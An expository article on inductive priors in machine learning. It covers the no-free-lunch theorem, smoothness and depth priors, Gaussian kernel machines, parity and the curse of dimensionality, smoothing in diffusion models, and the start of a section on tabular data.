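# Inductive priors for learning algorithms: smoothness, depth and the lists of general assumptions

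## Why a learner needs assumptions

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. A spam filter, for example, starts from emails that people have already sorted and must then sort new ones. Many different rules agree on the old emails but disagree on the new ones, so the program (the learner) needs some preference among rules that does not come from the emails. Researchers call this preference the learner's inductive bias, or its prior. Two of the most studied are the smoothness prior, which is the assumption that similar inputs usually have similar outputs, and the depth prior, which is the assumption that the right rule consists of simpler rules applied in several steps.

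### Six examples out of eight

Suppose a learner has to find a rule that answers yes or no to every three-bit input, such as 011. There are eight inputs with two possible answers each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The learner then sees six examples, in which the correct answer is no for 000, 001, 010 and 100, and yes for 011 and 101. Each example halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves four.

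| Rule that fits all six examples | Answer on 110 | Answer on 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if at least two bits are 1 | yes | yes |
| Yes if exactly two bits are 1 | yes | no |
| Yes if the last bit is 1 and so is at least one other | no | yes |
| Yes if the last bit is 1 and so is exactly one other | no | no |

On each unseen input, two of the four rules output yes and two output no. Even if the learner found out the answer for 110, the two remaining rules would still output different answers for 111.

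Two learners could approach this problem differently. The first ignores the order of the bits and counts only the 1s. Both inputs it has seen with two 1s were yes, so it answers yes on 110. The second looks up the seen inputs that differ from the new one in a single bit. For 110 these are 010 and 100, which were both no, so it answers no. Both learners reproduce all six examples correctly, and the examples give no reason to prefer either one.

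Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs already seen, exactly k^(n−m) rules remain, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer on an unseen input. (Here that is four rules, and two for each answer.) More data does not help much, because realistic problems have too many inputs for anyone to see most of them. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos considers a learner given a million examples of a yes/no function of 100 yes/no variables. The function has 2^100 inputs, about 10^30, and on those it has not seen, a learner without further assumptions can do no better than flip a coin.

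A learner that starts out neutral, giving every rule the same probability, learns nothing from the data about inputs it has not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues show that after any number of examples, the rules that fit them are still equally probable, so each of the k possible answers on an unseen input keeps its initial probability of 1/k. A learner also cannot get its preference for some rules purely from past problems, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning task, and the same calculation applies. Past success is a reason to keep a preference only if we already assume that new problems will resemble old ones.

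Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* defines a bias as anything, apart from agreement with the examples seen, that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques et al., 2025) uses a formal version, also from Mitchell, in which the bias is a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training examples and the new input, logically entails the learner's prediction. For the second learner above, the assumption is that an input has the same answer as the seen inputs one bit away from it. Given this assumption and the six examples, "no on 110" follows by deduction. For most modern learners, nobody can write out the assumptions this precisely, so descriptions of their bias stay rough. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means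 a probability distribution over rules before any data arrive, but machine learning researchers use it loosely for any inductive bias.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known formal result in this area comes from David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Wolpert showed that, for any two algorithms, there are "as many" target functions on which the first has lower error outside the training set as there are on which the second does. This holds for error measures such as the share of wrong answers. The toy problem shows why. Whatever a learner answers on 110 and 111, one of the four rules makes both answers right, two make one answer right, and one makes both wrong, so every learner averages one right answer out of two.

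Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the training data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that does best on the held-back part. Wolpert's example of an absurd learner, anti-cross-validation, keeps the method that does worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two perform equally well.

The theorem averages over all mathematically possible functions with equal weight. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that this equal weighting is a tool for proving things, not a description of the world. The theorem therefore does not show, as people often conclude, that learning is hopeless or that no method is really better than another. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that actually come up. Wolpert adds that showing the world is not uniform does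 not yet justify any particular algorithm. A world in which "exactly two bits are 1" turned up unusually often would also be non-uniform, but a learner that trusts neighbouring inputs would do worse than chance there, because it gets both unseen inputs wrong whenever that rule holds.

There is direct evidence that real problems are far from the uniform average. Random labels are almost always impossible to compress, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained models to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, to far less space than random labels would need. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels came from a uniform draw. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the broader claim that no real learning problem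 comes from a uniform draw, because smoothness, symmetry or sparsity (few of the variables matter) ties the answers on seen inputs to the answers on unseen ones.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object that Wolpert's theorem treats a learning algorithm as taking only data as input, so any bias must be built into the algorithm and justified for every problem. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that a person chooses for the problem at hand. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to that model. This explains how learning theory can rank algorithms despite the theorem, though somebody still has to choose the model.

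### The parts of a neural network

Much of the current work on inductive bias concerns neural networks, where choosing a model partly means choosing the network's shape. A neural network consists of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the function that a ReLU network computes as a large number of flat pieces joined at their edges.

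*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) defines a network's width as the number of units in its widest hidden layer. A network with k hidden layers has depth k+1, because the final weighted sum that produces the output also counts as a layer. Other authors count only hidden layers, so the same network can be described with two different depths in the literature.

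The toy problem needs only a very small network. Write s for the number of 1s in the input. Then

max(0, s − 1) − 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the rule "exactly two". The network has one hidden layer of width two, so its depth is two. Replace the weight −2 by −1 and the outputs become 0, 0, 1 and 1, the rule "at least two". The two numbers that the hidden layer passes on, max(0, s − 1) and max(0, s − 2), are a representation of the input, that is, a transformed version of it that the model computes and bases its prediction on.

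Training finds a network's weights. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, give the example of a network that has to distinguish electrons from protons using a particle detector's sensor readings. The training data are readings with known labels, 0 for electrons and 1 for protons. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for instance as the average squared difference. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes how the loss would change with every weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. After training, the researchers measure the loss on test data, which are examples not used in training. If the loss is much higher there, the network has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidents of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

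### Where assumptions enter

Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, name three places where people put prior knowledge into a learner.

Assumptions can enter through the representation of the data, meaning whatever a person does to the raw input before learning starts. Replacing the three bits with the number of 1s makes 110 the same input as 011 and 101. This settles the answer on 110, because it excludes every rule that gives those three inputs different answers. It leaves 16 of the 256 rules.

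The architecture is another. It fixes the family of functions that the machine can express. A single unit with no hidden layer, which outputs yes when a weighted sum of the three bits passes a threshold, cannot express "exactly two". Adding a third 1 to any two would have to lower the sum, so all three weights would have to be negative, and then 110 (a yes) would score below 000 (a no). The unit cannot express the last rule in the table either, for much the same reason. The two remaining rules both give yes on 111, so this architecture determines the answer on 111 but not on 110. A network with a hidden layer of two ReLU units can express all four rules, so it leaves the answer on 111 open as well.

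If a small family contains a rule that fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. This guarantee does not help anyone choose the family, though, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Almost everybody guesses f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The polynomial x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the three examples just as well and gives f(0) = 9. It belongs to the family of polynomials that begin with x³ − 4x². That family looks contrived, but not because of its size, since it and the family of straight lines each contain 361 functions.

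The last item on Bengio and LeCun's list is the loss together with a regularizer, a term that scores functions independently of the data. A common regularizer is the sum of the squared weights. In the small network above, the settings for "at least two" and "exactly two" both have zero loss on the six examples and differ only in one weight, which is −1 for "at least two" and −2 for "exactly two". That weight adds 1 to the sum in the first case and 4 in the second, so the regularizer favors "at least two".

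Work since 2007 has shown that the training procedure also belongs on the list. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, separate a restriction bias, which removes functions from consideration, from a preference bias, which ranks the functions that remain. They discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the training images of a standard dataset random labels. Ordinary networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so their architecture ruled out very little. With real labels, the same networks did well on new images, even without the usual regularizers. Some other preference must have been involved, and it probably came from gradient descent, which has to end at one of the many weight settings that fit the data. For linear models with at least as many input variables as examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient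 descent (which uses a few random examples per step) ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against treating this as an explanation of why networks generalize, because they know of no theorem that connects small weights or a short description of an individual function to accuracy on new data. The classical theorems concern the size of a whole family of functions.

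### Strong and broad priors

Some assumption is unavoidable, but it can be more or less specific. Bengio and LeCun start from the tasks an intelligent agent should be able to learn, such as seeing, hearing, planning and controlling a body. They call the functions behind these tasks the AI-set, and they take it to be a tiny part of the set of all functions. A strong prior, such as hand-designed features for recognizing faces, gives high probability to a very small set of functions, usually the ones relevant to a single task. A broad prior, such as smoothness, gives moderately high probability to a much wider range of useful functions, enough to cover a large part of the AI-set.

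In 2007 most applied work relied on strong priors, with a new hand-made design for every task. Bengio and LeCun called this approach "defeatism". They called it "denial" to believe that a generic method with a guarantee against overfitting is enough, because such a method represents only a narrow class of functions efficiently. They recommended "optimism", which meant looking for models that cover as much of the AI-set as possible with as little task-specific knowledge as possible.

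That can work only if the AI-set has a short description. Bengio and LeCun argue that it may, using an example that LeCun published with John Denker in 1992. Millions of fibres run from the eye to the visual areas of the brain. If every way of connecting them were equally likely, the genome would be far too small to specify the right one, and a lifetime too short to learn it. But a good wiring keeps neighbouring points next to each other, and chemical gradients can specify that with little information. Brains develop in the same physical world that they have to model, so a useful assumption about that world may also be easy to state within it. One example does not establish this for everything in the AI-set, and Bengio and LeCun say only that it allows one to hope.

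Bengio and LeCun also use a thought experiment to show that broad priors need not be smoothness priors. Suppose a learner favours functions that have a short program in C (a simplicity prior). The sine function and the parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, both go up and down many times, so they are hard for a learner that relies on similar inputs having similar outputs. Both have very short C programs, so the learner that favours short programs would need few examples to find them. Bengio and LeCun did not propose this as a practical method.

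The optimistic strategy has held up well. Goldblum and colleagues describe how specialized systems gave way to a few general architectures. By 2024 one of these, the transformer, handled many tasks that had each used a different kind of system. Goldblum and colleagues also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables have no spatial layout for such networks to exploit, but the networks were still accurate enough on new rows for the researchers to prove non-trivial guarantees about their accuracy.

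Bengio and LeCun considered depth the most promising broad prior. They acknowledged that not every function breaks down into levels of simpler ones, but bet that most functions people and animals learn do, since people learn simple concepts first and build later ones from them. They were much more doubtful about smoothness, the broad prior in most of the popular methods of the time. They accepted it as reasonable for many applications but argued that it is not enough on its own to learn functions that vary a lot.

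## Gaussian kernel machines: learning from smoothness alone

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with its training examples. Much machine learning research in the mid-2000s dealt with kernel machines, and they were the main target of Bengio and LeCun's doubts about smoothness. The most common version uses a Gaussian kernel and assumes little besides smoothness, so it is a good test of how much a learner can do with that assumption alone.

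### A weighted sum of bumps

Given training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the machine computes

f(x) = b + α₁·K(x, x₁) + α₂·K(x, x₂) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ).

Here b is a constant, the α's are weights that training determines, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²),

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between u and v. It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so its graph around a training example is a bump. To predict at x, the machine takes the height of every bump at x, multiplies it by that bump's weight and adds up the results. For a yes/no question, the answer is the sign of f.

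The width σ determines how far each example's influence reaches. With σ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 37% of its weight, one at distance 2 contributes about 2%, and one at distance 3 contributes almost nothing. With σ = 3, the same three examples contribute 89%, 64% and 37%.

The three-bit problem from the previous section illustrates this preference. With σ = 1 and b = 0, we can choose the six weights so that f is exactly +1 on the two examples labelled yes and −1 on the four labelled no. Then f is −0.60 on 110 and 0.87 on 111, so the machine answers no on 110 and yes on 111. The earlier learner that looked up the seen inputs one bit away would give the same answers. Other widths change the two numbers but not their signs. Of the four rules that fit the data, the machine has learned "yes if the last bit is 1 and so is at least one other".

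Kernel methods differ mainly in how they set the weights. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes and gives many examples a weight of zero. The older Nadaraya-Watson estimator uses the training labels as weights and divides each bump's height by the sum of all the heights, so the prediction is a weighted average of the labels. The nearest-neighbour method fits the same formula if K is 1/k for the k closest examples and 0 for all others. Bengio and LeCun describe all such machines as template matchers, in which the templates are the training examples and learning only adjusts how much each match counts.

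Bengio and LeCun count f as smooth only if both its values and its slopes are similar at nearby inputs. A person can add other knowledge about the task only through how they describe the inputs or which inputs they count as close.

### The curse of dimensionality

A method that averages over nearby examples makes two kinds of error, apart from the noise in the data. If the bumps are wide, the average includes examples from places where the right answer is different, so the prediction flattens out real changes. This error is called bias. If the bumps are narrow, only a few examples count, so the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. This error is called variance. For k nearest neighbours with noise of variance v in each label, the variance of the prediction is v/k.

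Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, start from a standard formula that combines the two errors for a wide class of kernel estimators:

expected error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴.

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input variables, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the variance. A region of width σ in d dimensions has a volume proportional to σ^d, so about nσ^d examples fall inside it, and the variance is inversely proportional to that number. The second term is the squared bias, which grows quickly with the width.

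The best width balances the two error terms. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ^(4+d) = dC₁/(4C₂n), so the best σ shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+d)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the error is proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), which is n^(−0.8) in one dimension and n^(−0.29) in ten. Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension and about eleven times as many in ten.

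Suppose 1,000 examples give an acceptable error in one dimension. To reach the same error in d dimensions, a learner needs roughly 1,000^((4+d)/5) examples.

| Input dimensions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 250 million |
| 20 | 250 trillion |

These are orders of magnitude, since the calculation ignores the constants. The exponential growth comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. If data fill a unit cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides of 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred. In high dimensions, a neighbourhood with enough examples to average over covers most of the range of every variable, so its members are not near each other. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality in 1961, in work on control.

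### Data that lie on a surface

The table does not rule out learning from images with thousands of pixels, because the error depends on the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, not on the number of input variables. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable are points in a space with one dimension per pixel, but they all lie on a single closed curve because only the angle of the turntable varies. Halving the width of the neighbourhood around one photograph halves the number of photographs inside it, as it would on a line. The nearest-neighbour method uses only distances between close examples, and over short stretches the straight-line distance is almost the same as the distance along the curve, so the d in the error formula is 1. The manifold assumption, that real data lie near such low-dimensional surfaces, later became an entry in the 2013 list of general assumptions.

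This helps less when the surface has many dimensions or bends sharply. Bengio and LeCun give the example of handwritten letters on a 20 by 20 pixel grid. Shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting a letter takes six parameters, and handwriting style, stroke width and uneven stretching add many more. The surface also bends sharply. As a W moves from left to right across the grid, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels, so the nearest template is often the wrong letter. If a pattern consists of two shapes that can each appear at any of 1,000 positions, a machine that matches whole images needs a million templates.

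Neural networks do learn high-dimensional tasks, so Favero (2025) infers in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, as most researchers now do, that the data must have a hidden structure that makes these tasks learnable. He studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector at every position of an image, in the limit of infinite width, where their training can be analysed mathematically as kernel learning. These networks escape the curse of dimensionality if the target depends only on small patches of the input. A kernel machine can thus do well in many dimensions if its kernel contains the right assumption in addition to smoothness.

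### Counting variations instead of dimensions

Bengio and colleagues argue that how hard a function is for a local learner depends on how often the function varies, and that the dimension matters only indirectly. A function of one variable that goes up and down many times can be harder to learn than a function of a thousand variables that hardly changes. They turned this into theorems in the 2005 report and in a shorter paper by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*.

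One of these theorems limits how many times a straight line can cross the boundary between two classes. Michael Schmitt proved in 2002 that, in one dimension, a sum of k Gaussian bumps of equal width plus a constant can be zero at no more than 2k points. Along a straight line through a space of any dimension, each bump is again a Gaussian of the same width, so the limit of 2k still holds. A boundary that some line crosses m times therefore needs at least m/2 bumps. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a wavy boundary that one line crosses 19 times. The machine needs at least 10 Gaussians to represent it, although a sine function with a few parameters describes it completely. They note that the theorem applies only to the exact boundary. If most of the data lie far from the waves, a straight boundary would make few mistakes, and two Gaussians are enough to draw one.

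Another theorem concerns label propagation, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The learner connects similar examples in a graph and spreads the known labels along the connections. It minimizes a cost that rises when an estimate differs from a known label or when two connected examples have different estimates. Label propagation can never produce more connected regions of positive or negative estimates than there are labelled examples, because each region must contain a labelled example. If a positive region had none, setting its estimates to zero would bring them closer to those of the neighbours outside, which are all zero or below, without affecting the fit to any known label. The cost would fall, so the original estimates could not have minimized it.

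A chessboard pattern shows how many labels this can require. Eight alternating stripes along each of two variables make 64 regions, so the learner needs at least 64 labels. The same pattern in ten variables has 8^10 regions, about a billion, even though one sentence can describe it. The proof covers graphs that connect each example only to its neighbours. Bengio and colleagues conjecture that the same result holds for graphs that connect all examples with weights that fade with distance.

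Wider bumps do not help. When σ is large compared with the spread of the data, the boundary of a support vector machine approaches a flat plane, which cannot follow many variations either. When σ is small, the direction of the boundary at any point depends almost entirely on nearby examples, so the machine needs examples in every small neighbourhood of the region of interest. If the region has radius R, the neighbourhoods have radius r and the surface has d dimensions, covering the region can take around (R/r)^d neighbourhoods. Bengio and colleagues present this last argument as a conjecture about all local kernels and give reasons for it, but no full proof.

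### Parity

One of the 2005 theorems concerns the parity of d bits (whether the number of 1s is even or odd). Changing any single bit changes the parity, so every input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite answer, which makes parity a very poor fit for the smoothness prior. Bengio and colleagues proved that a machine with Gaussians of one fixed width, centred on points of the data space, needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians, half the number of possible inputs, to get the parity of every input right. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 Gaussians, and therefore at least as many training examples.

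The proof first leaves out the constant b and begins with a single bit, so the only inputs are 0 and 1. Write γ for the height of a bump at distance 1, a number between 0 and 1. Parity requires

f(0) = α₀ + γα₁ > 0 and f(1) = α₁ + γα₀ < 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − γ)(α₀ − α₁) > 0, so α₀ is larger than α₁. If α₀ were zero or negative, α₁ would be negative, and f(0) could not be positive. So α₀ is positive and, by the same reasoning, α₁ is negative.

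For more bits, we can split the inputs into those that end in 0 and those that end in 1, so that each input has a twin in the other half that differs only in the last bit. On the half that ends in 0, a bump centred on a twin has the same shape as a bump centred on the original but is γ times as high. The machine therefore behaves on that half like a machine for one bit fewer, in which each input has the weight α + γα′, where α′ is the weight of its twin. If the claim holds for one bit fewer, this combined weight is positive when the number of 1s is even and negative when it is odd. On the other half, the combined weight is γα + α′ and has the opposite sign. These are the same two inequalities as in the one-bit case, so α and α′ must both be non-zero and have opposite signs. By induction, for any number of bits d, a machine without b needs all 2^d weights to be non-zero, positive on even inputs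 and negative on odd ones.

The constant b can reduce the number of non-zero weights by at most half. Every input has the same number of other inputs at each distance, so 2^d equally weighted bumps add up to the same height at every input. Adding b to the prediction is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed amount β to every weight. If a machine with a constant solved parity with fewer than 2^(d−1) non-zero weights, more than half of its weights would be zero, so at least one even input and at least one odd input would have weight zero. Replacing b by adding β to every weight would give both inputs the weight β, but they need weights of opposite sign. The machine therefore needs at least 2^(d−1) non-zero weights. This bound is exact, because a negative b with equal positive weights on all even inputs solves the problem.

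The theorem covers only machines that are right on every input, so in principle a machine with fewer Gaussians might still be right on most of them. But in all of Bengio and colleagues' parity experiments, the error on new strings was 50% or more. In one, they trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 possible strings of 15 bits and tested it on 20,000 others. It got every training example right and 90% of the test strings wrong. Most of the test strings were one bit away from a training example, and the machine gave them that example's answer, which for parity is always wrong. Reversing its answers would have made it right on 90% of the test strings, but only because the training strings were dense enough.

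### Does parity count against smoothness or against learning?

Parity is a toy problem, and critics could object that it is weak evidence about Gaussians, smoothness or useful tasks. Bengio and colleagues examined the objection about Gaussians. If the centres can lie anywhere, not only on data points, d + 1 Gaussians are enough. The construction places them at equal steps along the diagonal from 00…0 to 11…1, with weights alternating between +1 and −1. The point on the diagonal closest to a string depends only on how many 1s the string has, so the nearest Gaussian is the one for that number, and the sign of its weight gives the parity. For 20 bits, this takes 21 Gaussians instead of 524,288.

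The difficulty of parity thus comes from using the training examples as templates. A machine with free centres is a network with one hidden layer, whose units adapt to the task. However, the construction only guarantees that the output has the right sign. With 20 bits and σ = 0.2, the output for a string with ten 1s is about 10^(−55), because such a string is far from the diagonal. A training procedure that follows small changes in the output would have great difficulty finding this solution.

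Other assumptions make parity easy to learn, as in Bengio and LeCun's thought experiment about short C programs. A practical method is to assume that the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits. Each example then gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 if the corresponding bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. If 100 has an odd result, then c₁ = 1. If 110 has an even result, then c₁ + c₂ = 0, so c₂ = 1. If 011 has an odd result, then c₂ + c₃ = 1, so c₃ = 0. These three examples identify the subset, and with 20 bits, slightly more than 20 random examples are usually enough. The learner has a strong prior that excludes every function except the 2^d parities of d bits. It is also fragile, because it needs labels without errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats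 parity with noisy labels as a separate and much harder problem.

Neural networks, the main alternative to kernel machines, do not solve parity easily either. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parities, in which the answer depends on only k of n bits and the learner does not know which. They used stochastic gradient descent to train many types of small network, including transformers, on random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with k equal to 2, 3 or 4. For every combination, with a suitable step size, at least 20% of runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. The error stayed near 50% for most of each run, then dropped suddenly.

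The wait is long because a partly right guess does no better than a wrong one. Suppose the true subset is bits 3, 8 and 17, and a learner tries bits 3, 8 and 16. Over random strings, the parity of the guessed bits agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, just as it would for a completely wrong guess. A learner that works only with approximate averages over many examples, as gradient descent largely does, therefore gets almost no feedback until it has found the whole subset. Theorists call this the statistical query setting, and any method in it needs on the order of n^k queries. The examples do contain enough information to find the subset. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, so about 15 yes/no answers could in principle identify the right one.

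Barak and colleagues found that the networks were not searching at random. None of a million runs succeeded early, whereas some would have in a random search. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and that training amplifies this difference step by step, long before accuracy improves. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) still describes the mechanism the same way. The successful networks had learned which bits matter, which a machine with a fixed kernel cannot do. Some were so small that no fixed kernel of that size could represent all the sparse parities well. Networks also find parities more easily when the target contains simpler terms that lead up to them, as the section on deep quadratic functions explains.

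With many relevant bits, even this advantage disappears. The statistical query argument shows only that every learner fails on some parity, so it does not explain why the single parity of all the bits is so hard. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network can represent the parity of s bits with s + 1 units. But when the weights start at random values from a Gaussian distribution, the part of the gradient that depends on the parity is tiny. For 200 relevant bits, the quantity that controls it has a mean square below about 10^(−21). The proof adds a little random noise to every training step, a standard device in such proofs, and shows that the weights then drift at random, so that improving on a useless network takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with s.

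In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that the starting weights matter a great deal. They write each bit as +1 or −1 and start every hidden-layer weight at +1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability. The weighted sum that a unit computes then depends only on the number of positions where its weights and the input disagree. Whether that number is even or odd reveals the parity of the input, up to a flip that is fixed for each unit. The final layer only has to combine these signals, and with enough units a single step of gradient descent on its weights gives perfect accuracy. With Gaussian starting weights, the same network does no better than guessing after any practical number of steps. Small deviations from ±1, of order 1/d, do no harm, but large ones do. The ±1 weights therefore act as a prior that happens to suit parity, much like the restriction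 to parities in the equation-solving method.

So the 2005 theorem correctly describes a limit of learning from smoothness, but parity is poor evidence that another general-purpose learner would do much better on such functions. Images support Bengio and colleagues more directly, because nearest templates are often wrong there and learners with different assumptions did better.

### Smoothness in diffusion models

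Smoothness is still useful in current systems, including diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. To train one, researchers add noise at many levels to the training images. A neural network learns the score function, which gives, for any noisy image, the direction in which images become more probable. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while the noise level falls.

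For a finite set of training images μ₁ to μ_M, there is an exact formula for the score at noise level σ:

score(x) = Σ wⱼ(x)·(μⱼ − x)/σ².

The weight wⱼ(x) is the height at x of a Gaussian bump centred on μⱼ, divided by the sum of the heights of all the bumps at x. These are the Nadaraya-Watson weights, except that the kernel here has 2σ² in place of σ². The exact score therefore points from the noisy image towards a weighted average of the training images, and the noise level acts as the bump width.

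If the squared distances from x to two training images are 1.0 and 1.1, the closer image's relative weight grows quickly as the noise falls. It has 1.2 times the weight of the other at σ = 0.5, 148 times at σ = 0.1, and almost 500 million times at σ = 0.05. In the last steps a single training image determines the direction, and the process ends at that image. A model that had learned the exact score would therefore only copy its training data.

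Real diffusion models mostly produce new images because their networks do not learn the exact score. This is partly because of the length of training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that a model starts to generate good images at one point in training and starts to reproduce training images only later. Stopping between these two points gives good images without copies. With enough training data relative to its size, a network cannot fit the exact score at all.

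In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) compared the learned score with the exact one. At a low noise level, a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 gave directions that differed from the exact ones by 43 degrees on average. A network trained on 1,200 photographs, 1,000 of pet cats and 200 of caracals, differed by 6 degrees and often copied its training images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that networks generalize here by smoothing the weights on the training images, so that several nearby images influence the result, not only the closest.

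They then deliberately strengthened the smoothing in two ways. First, they stopped telling the network the noise level. Each training image then contributes according to the noise level that best fits its own distance from x, which spreads the weights over more images. Second, they divided the logarithm of each weight by a temperature T before normalizing. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T grows the weights become more equal. In this second version, they also withheld the noise level and computed the training target from only the K nearest training images.

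Each model trained on the cat photographs generated 1,000 images. Zhou and colleagues counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than two thirds of its distance to the second nearest. For CIFAR-10, where this test did not distinguish between the methods, they generated 100,000 images per model, used a computer to pick out those suspiciously close to a training image, and had a person check them.

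| Method | Cats: copies in 1,000 | CIFAR-10: copies in 100,000 | CIFAR-10 without three repeated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 128 | 514 | 324 |
| No noise level | 92 | 447 | 264 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 10 | not tested | 530 | 238 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 30 | 11 | 426 | 172 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 100 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| T = 7/σ, K = 10 | 4 | not tested | not tested |

On the cat photographs, the number of copies falls from 128 to 4. The copy test slightly favours the smoothing methods, because it only catches images that are close to exactly one training image. A blend of two training images passes, and a high temperature makes the network more likely to produce blends. Some of the results do look new, such as a grey cat with the face of a caracal but short ears.

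On CIFAR-10 the benefit is smaller, and one smoothed model made more copies than standard training did. Three car images account for this, because they are repeated in the training set, some more than 50 times. Their nearest neighbours are identical pictures, so smoothing by averaging over neighbours does not prevent copying them. Without these three images, the strongest smoothing almost halved the number of copies. Zhou and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training.

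Too much smoothing harms the images, as the bias term in the error formula would suggest. The Fréchet inception distance, a common quality score, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. On CIFAR-10, standard training scored 6.5. With T = 7/σ and K = 100, the score rose to 50.8 because the average included images that were near in pixels but showed quite different things, which blurred the results. Zhou and colleagues then chose the 100 neighbours by distance in the internal representation of an image-recognition network that others had already trained. With the same temperature, the score was 8.0.

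## Tabular data: where neural networks are too smooth

Gradient descent gives ordinary neural networks a preference for smoothness, similar to the one a Gaussian kernel machine assumes explicitly. This preference does little harm on photographs, but for years it reduced their accuracy on tables. In a table, each row is a case, such as a bank customer, and each column is a different kind of fact about it, such as age, income or missed payments. Ensembles of decision trees remained the best method for tables long after networks had become the dominant method for images and text.

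### Decision trees and the 2022 benchmark

A decision tree sorts rows with yes/no questions about one column at a time, such as whether income is above 40,000. All rows that end up in the same group get the same prediction, so a graph of the predictions consists of flat steps. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for gradient boosting.

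Many papers around 2020 reported networks that beat boosted trees, but each used its own small set of tables. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) built a common benchmark of 45 datasets. They left out time series, games with deterministic outcomes and tables so easy that a linear model did nearly as well as a complex one. They used at most 10,000 training rows per dataset and gave every model a random search of about 400 runs, training it with randomly chosen settings each time and keeping the version that did best on held-back data.

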